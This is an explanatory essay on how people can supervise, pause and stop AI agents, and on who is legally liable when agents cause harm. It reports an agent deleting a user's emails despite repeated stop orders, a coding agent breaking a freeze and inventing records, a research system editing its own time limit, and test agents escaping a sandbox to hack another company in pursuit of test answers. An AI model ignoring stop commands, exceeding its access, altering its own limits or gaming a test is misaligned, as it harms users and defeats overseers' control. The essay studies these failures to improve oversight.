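Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear the inbox. Yue ran to the Mac mini computer that hosted it and ended its processes. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental incident monitor, puts the losses at hundreds of emails.

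Afterwards the agent acknowledged breaking her rule and promised not to do it again, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise was text in a conversation, like the instruction the software had already lost.

### A light that showed the command

A reassurance can be false without any dishonesty. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open when it should have closed within seconds. A light on the control panel indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed the valve had shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close.

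The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the core was badly damaged. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of an indicator for the valve's actual position among the root causes, and notes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

The operators did have independent evidence that the valve was open, but an independent instrument is much less useful once people have got used to ignoring it. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F (141°C), and an emergency procedure stated that 200°F (93°C) indicated an open valve. The pipe had already run hot for some time because of a small leak, so the crew explained the reading away.

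An agent's report can have the same defect as the light. Suppose an agent sends a bank a file of 300 payments. The bank's software returns "accepted" within a second, and the agent reports "payments sent". That night the software rejects twelve of the payments. The report accurately described the command, but twelve people had not been paid.

An agent's plan is even weaker evidence of what has happened. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere on a model that tried to upload something to an outside system, even though its written reasoning described replying without using any tools. A supervisor who reads a reassurance should therefore work out whether it describes a plan, a command or an observed result and, if it describes a result, who observed it.

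### A procedure for disputed reassurances

Suppose a garden-supply retailer has an agent move 80,000 customer records to a new database and then delete the old one. The agent reports that it has copied and verified every record and will delete the old database at 6 p.m., before the hosting contract runs out. The supervisor notices that the new database takes up a third less disk space than the old one. When she asks about this, the agent replies that all is well.

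1. Pause the agent, or at least block the action in doubt. Here the supervisor withdraws the agent's permission to delete anything. This comes first because every other step takes time, and at 6 p.m. the evidence would disappear along with the data. Yue began by asking her agent for an explanation, and it kept deleting.

2. Preserve the records. The supervisor saves the conversation, the agent's commands, the logs of both databases and a copy of the data, all in a place the agent can't write to. (The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents from the logs in any case.) If possible, she does this before closing the agent's session, which may erase its working memory. The copy also makes testing safer, because some tests change the thing they test. A rollback, for example, can overwrite newer data.

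3. Check the facts by a route that doesn't pass through the agent. The supervisor or a colleague logs in to both databases and counts the records. They don't reuse the agent's own verification script, because if it skipped blank records the first time it will skip them again. Counting isn't enough either. Lemkin found that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, and invented customers would make the total look right. So they also look up customers from old invoices. If a tenth of the records were damaged, a random sample of 50 would miss the problem about once in 200 attempts. If only 1% were damaged, it would miss it 61% of the time, so software that compares every record is better.

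4. Decide on the basis of the check. The agent may resume, resume with tighter limits, or repeat part of the work, or a person may take over. If the result is unclear, the deletion waits.

5. Escalate if the check finds a serious problem, if it can't settle a question with high stakes, or if somebody wants to go ahead regardless. The person who owns the risk should see the evidence and not just the agent's summary of it. With a high-risk system, the operator may also have a legal duty to suspend use and report.

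6. Record the disagreement, including what the agent reported, why the supervisor doubted it, what the check found and who decided. This is worth doing even if the agent was right. Several false alarms about disk space would suggest that the supervisor needs a better measure, while two confirmed gaps would suggest that nobody should accept this agent's migration reports unchecked.

Escalation also brings in someone who hasn't spent hours working from the same assumptions. About two hours into the accident at Three Mile Island, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked by telephone whether anyone had shut the backup valve below the stuck one. The operators shut it at 6:22 a.m. The investigators could not establish whether his question prompted them to, because one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Either way, the suggestion may well have come from someone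 who wasn't there at the start.

### Asking a second agent

Asking a second agent whether the report looks right adds almost nothing if that agent sees only the report.

Suppose the first agent would have written the same report whether or not it had copied every record. The second agent would then receive the same text and be equally likely to approve it either way. Once the supervisor has the report, that approval is therefore no evidence about the database. The second agent might still spot something the supervisor overlooked, such as totals that don't add up, but it can't spot missing records that the report doesn't mention.

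A second agent with its own read-only access to both databases would be a real check. In earlier experiments with robots and coding agents, a separate model could catch most false claims when it had the camera images or work records to compare them with.

Two agents may share a weakness. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of faults would get past both. But if they use the same underlying model, the second might miss 80% of the faults that the first missed, and 16% of all faults would get past both. A supervisor who sees two approvals might then feel far safer than they should.

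The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more favourable to using agents to check other agents. They recommend that redundant agents validate each other's outputs, that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve actions with high stakes. They don't report how well this works, and one of their scenarios shows how it can fail: overloaded agents make up results, and other agents accept them as true. Agents that check agents are probably worth having for routine work that nobody would otherwise look at, but they are a poor way to settle a specific doubt when a person could count the records in ten minutes.

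### Stopping from outside

If Yue's messages reached her agent at all, they arrived as more text for the model to interpret. They could stop the agent only if the model read them, put them ahead of its task and acted on them. Ending the processes on the computer did not depend on the model doing any of this.

Lemkin had a similar problem with his freeze. The Register reported that on 20 July he posted that there was no way to enforce one in applications like Replit, and that the agent broke it again seconds later. Masad's remedies were mostly changes to the platform. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the code, which would enforce a freeze without relying on the agent retaining the instruction.

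A limit outside the conversation can still fail if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A supervisor therefore needs a way to stop the agent that the agent cannot ignore or edit. Usually this means ending its processes, cutting its network connection, or revoking its access to the system it is acting on. Revoking access is often best, because it also stops any helper agents that use the same credentials and may not require reaching a particular computer. Yue could perhaps have revoked the agent's access to her mailbox from her phone.

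The lesson of the valve light applies here too, because pressing "stop" only sends a command. The supervisor has to confirm that the agent has stopped, for example by checking whether the number of emails is still falling. The operator should also rehearse this from wherever the supervisor is likely to be. The six cyber agencies recommend testing the procedures for containing a compromised agent, and the same rehearsal would work for one that is merely mistaken.

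### When a pause is worth its cost

Pausing every time something looks odd would cause large losses, so the supervisor needs some idea of when a pause is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that there is a problem, *L* the loss a pause would prevent if there is one, and *C* the loss the pause itself would cause.

If the supervisor pauses, the company pays *C* whether or not anything is wrong. If she lets the agent continue, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. She should therefore pause when:

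*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose the Ohio retailer would lose $200,000 if it deleted the old database and the new one turned out to be incomplete. Extending the hosting contract would cost $2,000. Based on the disk space, the supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance of a problem. The expected loss from going ahead is then $20,000, ten times the cost of pausing. She should pause whenever the chance of a problem is above 1% ($2,000/$200,000), so she should pause even if she is 98% sure that the agent is right.

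The threshold varies enormously with the circumstances:

| Decision | Loss a pause would avert | Cost of pausing | Pause if the chance of a problem exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old database on the day its contract ends | $200,000 | $2,000 | 1% |
| The same deletion with a month left on the contract | $200,000 | $50 | 0.025% |
| Send a newsletter that may contain a wrong date | $500 | $200 | 40% |

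How good would the agent's reassurance have to be to justify going ahead? A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 that there is a problem, and the threshold of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. To get from one to the other, the reassurance has to divide the odds by 11:

(1/9) ÷ (1/99) = 11

So the agent would have to be at least eleven times as likely to give this reassurance when all is well as when something is wrong. The pooled ratio for clean reports in OverclaimBench was about 1.24. At that ratio, the message would lower the chance of a problem from 10% to 8.2%, and the expected loss from going ahead would still be over $16,000. OverclaimBench didn't test database migration, but the retailer's agent would need to be far more candid than the agents it did test before its word alone could justify going ahead.

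Asking again doesn't solve this, because every answer comes from the same agent with the same information. Twelve reassurances would be enough if each were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.24, but here the twelfth adds almost nothing to the first. The supervisor should also avoid counting the same message twice. If she had already read the agent's assurance when she arrived at 10%, that figure includes it.

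The supervisor's 10% is only a guess at *p*, and a different supervisor might have guessed 4% or 25%. Here the difference doesn't matter, because all three are well above the 1% threshold. The rule is much less helpful when the guess is close to the threshold, as it might be for the newsletter. The operator can help by working out *C*/*L* for its most important actions in advance, so that the supervisor only has to estimate *p* at 5:40 p.m.

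*L* covers only what a pause can still prevent. If the agent has already deleted everything, pausing it prevents little, although it may keep the agent from overwriting the backups. If it is still deleting emails one after another, *L* shrinks with every minute. *L* should also include losses to other people. Andrew Bird lost nothing when his agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, so a calculation that counted only his own interests would never have justified a pause. The rule can't put a dollar value on somebody's life, so an operator whose agent could kill someone should decide in advance when it must stop, rather than leave a supervisor to weigh the delay in dollars.

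### When the supervisor is wrong

If the chance of a mistake is 10%, the agent is right nine times out of ten. The new database may simply compress text better than the old one. If the supervisor took her doubt as proof and ordered the agent to copy everything again, she might end up with two records for each of 80,000 customers.

Pausing therefore requires less evidence than overruling. The pause was justified if the chance that the agent was wrong was above 1%, because waiting would do much less harm than losing the data. Replacing the agent's answer with her own makes sense only if hers is more likely to be right or if the mistake it would avoid is much worse than the one it would risk. If both mistakes are equally bad, the chance that the agent is wrong must be above 50%. Between those two figures, she should check and leave the agent's answer in place until she knows more.

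Three Mile Island also illustrates this error. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, concluded that there was too much water, and shut one pump down and throttled the other. The level was misleading, and the automatic system was right. If they had left the pumps running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience. The same crew also trusted an indicator they should have doubted, and they made both mistakes because they misjudged the state of the reactor.

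Interrupting a system can itself cause harm. Suppose stopping the Ohio migration halfway carried a 2% chance of corrupting data, at a cost of $150,000. That risk would add $3,000 to the expected cost of a pause, raising it from $2,000 to $5,000 and the threshold for pausing from 1% to 2.5%. The supervisor should still pause at 10%, but she would do better to let the current batch finish and block only the deletion.

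In other cases the agent is keeping something running. If an agent controls the heating in a greenhouse in January and the supervisor doubts its temperature readings, switching the agent off could kill the plants by morning. She can instead set the heating to yesterday's level, stop the agent from changing it, and go and check a thermometer. The operator should work out this fallback before handing over control, because the supervisor may not have time to invent one. The operator also needs to decide what happens if she escalates and nobody answers. The safe default for a deletion is to wait, and for heating it is to keep the last setting known to work.

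### Why arguing doesn't settle it

The supervisor could also ask the agent to justify itself and see who has the better argument, which seems fair because the agent may have information she lacks. But AI systems have become very good at winning arguments, and that depends on more than being right.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders discuss British policy questions with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had three weeks to prepare. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further on a scale of 0 to 100. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

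The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the total number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

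A supervisor's situation differs from the study's, in which online volunteers discussed policy with AI systems that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. An agent that reports on a database normally has no such instruction, and the supervisor can check the database. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a supervisor who has to decide the same day.

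Another study is closer to the supervisor's problem because its questions had right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of their answers with an AI assistant. Only the participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust the assistant. Among them, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

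Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation was substantially more persuasive than the assistant's answer alone, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A supervisor who must question an agent might therefore ask for one short written answer rather than have a long exchange. No one has tested whether this protects supervisors, but it takes little effort.

If the agent backs down, that doesn't show its first report was wrong. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that a plausible opinion from a clinician could lead an AI system to abandon a correct medical decision, even when the researchers had made up the opinion to support a wrong answer. Claims of authority and repeated pressure also affected its decisions. A manager who keeps telling an agent that it must have made a mistake may get it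 to admit to one, whether or not the database shows one.

Talking to the agent can still help the supervisor find evidence. If it explains that the new database compresses text, she can ask the database administrator whether compression is on and how much space it normally saves. The agent's explanation may be correct and may save her an hour of searching, but she resumes the deletion because of the administrator's answer and the record comparison. Passi and Singh similarly warn that an agent's own account of why it acted is a poor substitute for an audit.

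### Authority to stop, without penalty

This only works if the supervisor is allowed to do it, but permission alone isn't enough. As Passi and Singh point out, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

For the retailer's supervisor, authority means that she can block the deletion without finding a manager first, has her own login to both databases, and can reach someone in IT by phone at half past five. It also means that she can commit the company to $2,000 for the hosting extension. Companies easily forget to grant this spending authority, but a supervisor can't really stop the agent if she isn't allowed to spend the money that stopping it requires.

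She also needs protection when the agent turns out to have been right, as it usually will. If she pauses whenever she puts the chance of a problem at 10%, and her estimates are accurate, she will find nothing in nine pauses out of ten, even though each pause was the correct decision given what she knew.

A penalty for unnecessary pauses would change her decision even if she cared about the company. Suppose a reprimand for a false alarm would be as bad for her as losing $500, while her share of the blame for a lost database would be as bad as losing $2,000. Considering only her own interests, she would pause when:

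*p* × $2,000 > (1 − *p*) × $500

This is true only if *p* is above 20%. The company needs her to pause when *p* is 1%, but it has given her a reason to let the agent continue at 10%, when the expected loss is $20,000. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, likewise says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that if there is a penalty, "no one's going to push the red button". That is his opinion, and nobody seems to have measured how much penalties deter people who supervise agents, but they probably do deter them.

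The operator's policy can protect anyone who calls a pause in good faith on the information available at the time. This protection has to cover informal penalties, such as a worse shift or a lower bonus. A manager should be able to overrule the supervisor, who may be wrong, but only in writing and under the manager's own name. This gives the manager a reason to look at the evidence and leaves a record of who accepted the risk.

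Protection doesn't cover a supervisor who stops an agent every afternoon to go home early. The operator can review her pauses as a group, using the record of disagreements. If she estimated a 10% chance of a problem on 60 occasions and never found one, her estimates are almost certainly too high, since accurate estimates would produce that result only about once in 550 times. She may need training or a better way to check. But if the true chance was 2%, finding no problems in 60 pauses would be unremarkable. For a decision like the retailer's, with a threshold of 1%, each pause would still have been justified.

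## Who is liable when an agent acts outside its instructions?

If nobody stops an agent in time, the person it harms may want compensation from the operator or the developer. Civil liability law, rather than regulatory duties, settles that claim, and courts have barely begun to apply it to agents. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The biggest test so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

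### What OpenAI knew and decided

OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that it had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out that the models had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test or break into another company's servers. They did both while looking for the answers to the test.

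OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used the company's disclosures to reconstruct what its staff had decided along the way:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. The runs continued. |
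| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board. They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that agents had administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the evaluations. |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
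| 19–21 July | An alert at OpenAI started an investigation. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, then stopped training, and found a last copy still running on 29 July. |

That makes 64 days from the first warning to the last shutdown. The warnings had reached different teams, according to Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, so the people who dealt with the July outage wiped the message board without knowing it was there. (This is Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*.)

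OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains two more facts that would matter to a court. The company already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these evaluations. Its models had also never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had given very persistent agents with reduced safeguards some problems that may have had no legitimate solution.

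Hugging Face lost control of some private data and credentials and had to clean up its systems. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of this from Hugging Face. In its August post, OpenAI says it found out through its own alert of 19 July. Either way, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. A company will find it harder to show that it was monitoring its agents carefully if their victim noticed the attack first.

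OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it can't blame a careless customer or a supplier that hid a defect. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports similar incidents at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites, also during testing.

### The lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that had not itself been hacked as far as it knew, filed the first lawsuit over the hack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided somebody had to sue after Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking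 law* (2026).

LASST filed its case in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking an injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law. LASST argues that it can sue over somebody else's computers because it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument has some chance of succeeding.

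Knowledge is harder to prove. California's computer crime law covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission or cause someone else's access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. The timeline supports the claim that some staff knew their agents were reaching the internet, but that isn't the same as knowing the agents would break into another company. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

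California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community or a large number of people. The unfair competition claim is based partly on OpenAI's assurances to the public that it tested its models under strict control. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

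IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The injunctions matter much more than the penalty. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

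Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in August over what it called a complete lack of oversight (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

In the EU, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act has an exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether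 the Act covers internal testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

None of these proceedings is designed to pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. For that it would have to bring a claim of its own.

### "The AI did it"

A company whose agent causes harm may argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada tried a similar argument in a small 2024 case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused to pay him.

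Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees.

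The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easier than Hugging Face's because Moffatt was a customer who relied on an answer to his question, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. But the tribunal asked what the company had done about its chatbot, and didn't need a theory of machine responsibility to do so.

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that such a defendant can't use as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law therefore covers the laboratory that trains a model, the vendor that adapts it and the shop that uses the result.

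AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't create a new claim, so a plaintiff still needs to show negligence or some other ground for liability. Defendants can still argue that their system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law also doesn't attribute an agent's "knowledge" to the company, so LASST can't rely on it to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

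The forbidden defence could be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A defendant can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent made the decision by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted the decision. A good lawyer will turn the first argument into the second, so if OpenAI makes an argument about autonomy, it will probably present it as one about foreseeability.

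### Negligence

Hugging Face's most obvious claim is negligence. The company would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution and:

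*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Take the monitoring software that OpenAI hadn't switched on. Suppose that running it on the evaluations would have cost $400,000, that a break-in at another company would cost the victim $20 million, and that the software would stop four break-ins out of five. (All of these figures are invented.) The result then depends on how likely a break-in looked at the time:

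| When OpenAI decides | Chance of a break-in | Loss the monitoring would avert, on average | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first warning | 1% | 0.8 × 1% × $20 million = $160,000 | No |
| On 7 July, after agents had gained administrator access | 10% | 0.8 × 10% × $20 million = $1.6 million | Yes |

With these numbers, skipping the monitoring becomes negligent once the chance of a break-in passes 2.5%. The warnings therefore matter more than the original decision to leave the safeguards off. In July, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that relaxing the safeguards might well have been reasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing an unrestrained model. That still seems fair. But he wrote before OpenAI disclosed the warnings of May and June, which make the restart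 on 7 July much harder to defend.

OpenAI would have defences. The people who approved the restart had fixed the faults they knew of, and the agents then found new ones. The company found that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved that system with hindsight from the investigation, and the July version might have missed more, so the finding is a weaker admission than it looks. A court would also have to decide whether to combine what separate teams knew, and courts differ on that.

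Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* sets out several problems with the formula. Nobody has good figures for the probability of harm, *P*, when a harm has never happened before, and a judge looking back after an accident will tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The burden of checking, *B*, can also be undefined. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, no amount of effort by a doctor will verify the result, and *B* "approaches infinity".

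That last argument is weaker than it seems, because checking every output isn't the only precaution. The hospital could test the system on old cases, order a biopsy before anyone operates, or not use the system for that purpose. OpenAI could likewise have postponed the test. The problem with *P* is more serious, though it becomes less so with each incident. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

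Nguyen and colleagues would not centre such a case on the models' behaviour. They argue that a company can use words like "rogue" and "misaligned" to present an ordinary management failure as a scientific mystery. They are right that investigators should start with who approved the restart and why. But the models' behaviour still matters, because a plaintiff has to show what a careful company would have expected these agents to do. Records of earlier cheating and escapes are some of the best evidence of that.

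### Can a company answer for an agent as it does for an employee?

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person perfectly. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so Hugging Face wouldn't have had to prove that any manager was careless.

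Vicarious liability doesn't yet extend to software. It makes one party liable for another's wrong, and an AI system is neither a legal person that can commit a wrong nor an employee.

Weil considers what would happen if the law changed to treat AI agents like employees. Employers are usually liable for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score on the test OpenAI had given them, so they resemble the first bouncer, and OpenAI would probably be liable.

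An agent that pursued a goal of its own, picked up by accident in training, would resemble the second case, so the company might owe nothing. This would be a strange result, because victims would lose their claim in the cases where an agent had gone furthest wrong, even though they had even less chance than the company of preventing it.

Hugging Face can still rely on ordinary vicarious liability, which makes OpenAI responsible for its human staff. If the people who restarted the evaluations were careless, OpenAI would have to pay for their negligence.

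### Product liability and the EU's new directive

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, and often the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. It fits the Hugging Face case badly because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and because American courts don't agree on when software counts as a product.

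The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider a system's ability to keep learning after its sale when judging this.

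The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Htin describes a further presumption, under which a court must presume that the AI caused the harm if its technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to explain. This description slightly overstates the help to victims, because the directive also requires them to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption, for example with its logs.

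But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. If a defective agent sold in 2027 wiped a shared server, a family could claim for its lost photographs, but an architect could not claim for lost work drawings. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company and because OpenAI never put the prototype on the market.

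Companies in the EU can still sue under national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Some activities are dangerous even when people are careful. Anyone who blasts with explosives, dusts crops from the air or keeps wild animals is generally liable for the resulting harm without proof of fault. This is called strict liability, and Weil argues that it should also apply to developing frontier AI.

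He gives two main reasons. First, negligence is hard for a victim to prove. The victim must establish what reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model is, when developers themselves can't verify that a model will behave, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Second, reasonable care may not be enough. OpenAI had rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and used an isolated test environment, yet the agents got out.

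Strict liability would also change how often companies take risks. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, a test still has a 1% chance of doing $20 million of damage to a stranger, an expected loss of $200,000. If the developer is liable only for negligence, the stranger bears that loss, and the developer can run the test even if it gains only $50,000 from it. If the developer is strictly liable, it will run the test only if it expects to gain more than $200,000.

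Weil recognises that this stops working when the damage exceeds what a developer could pay. A company worth $100 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. He would require developers to carry liability insurance, starting before release, because this incident came from an internal test. For risks that nobody will insure, he wants courts to consider punitive damages after smaller incidents, scaled to how bad those incidents could have been.

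Htin, a privacy and AI lawyer, prefers negligence to strict liability. He thinks strict liability for unforeseeable harms would act as a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development, because developers would have to pay for every misuse by people they never met. He also argues that strict liability suits static products better than systems that keep changing, whereas negligence can impose a continuing duty to monitor those systems.

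His alternative is to make negligence easier to prove. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could document that it had followed a recognised risk standard. An operator would be negligent if it put a person in charge of supervising an AI system without designing the job around what people can do, or without training them for the system's failures. Both developer and operator would have to monitor the system and report what went wrong.

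The objection about misuse isn't very strong against the version Weil supports. Under the bills he describes in Rhode Island and New York, the developer is liable even if it was careful, but only if neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent. A fraudster who misuses an open model would still be the one liable. The objection is stronger for a small developer who gives a model away and could lose everything over an accident that didn't result from anyone's carelessness.

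Htin's reliance on documented standards also has a weakness, because a company can follow a risk standard, file all the paperwork and still restart an evaluation it should have stopped. He would treat compliance as initial evidence of reasonable care. A plaintiff could presumably contest that evidence, but Hugging Face would then again have to prove what happened inside OpenAI.

For frontier developers testing dangerous abilities, Weil seems to have the better argument. The people at risk never agreed to the test and can't examine it, while the developer chooses how dangerous to make it. The later disclosures weaken his example, though, because they suggest that OpenAI might be liable under ordinary negligence law. For a business that buys a finished agent to answer emails or book deliveries, Htin's approach makes more sense. Such a business can take specific precautions that a court can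 evaluate, and it can't make the model itself safer.

A bill in Congress, which has not become law, would go some way towards Weil's position. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy presented on 1 October, would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*).

### A caterer's agent and a lorry full of flowers

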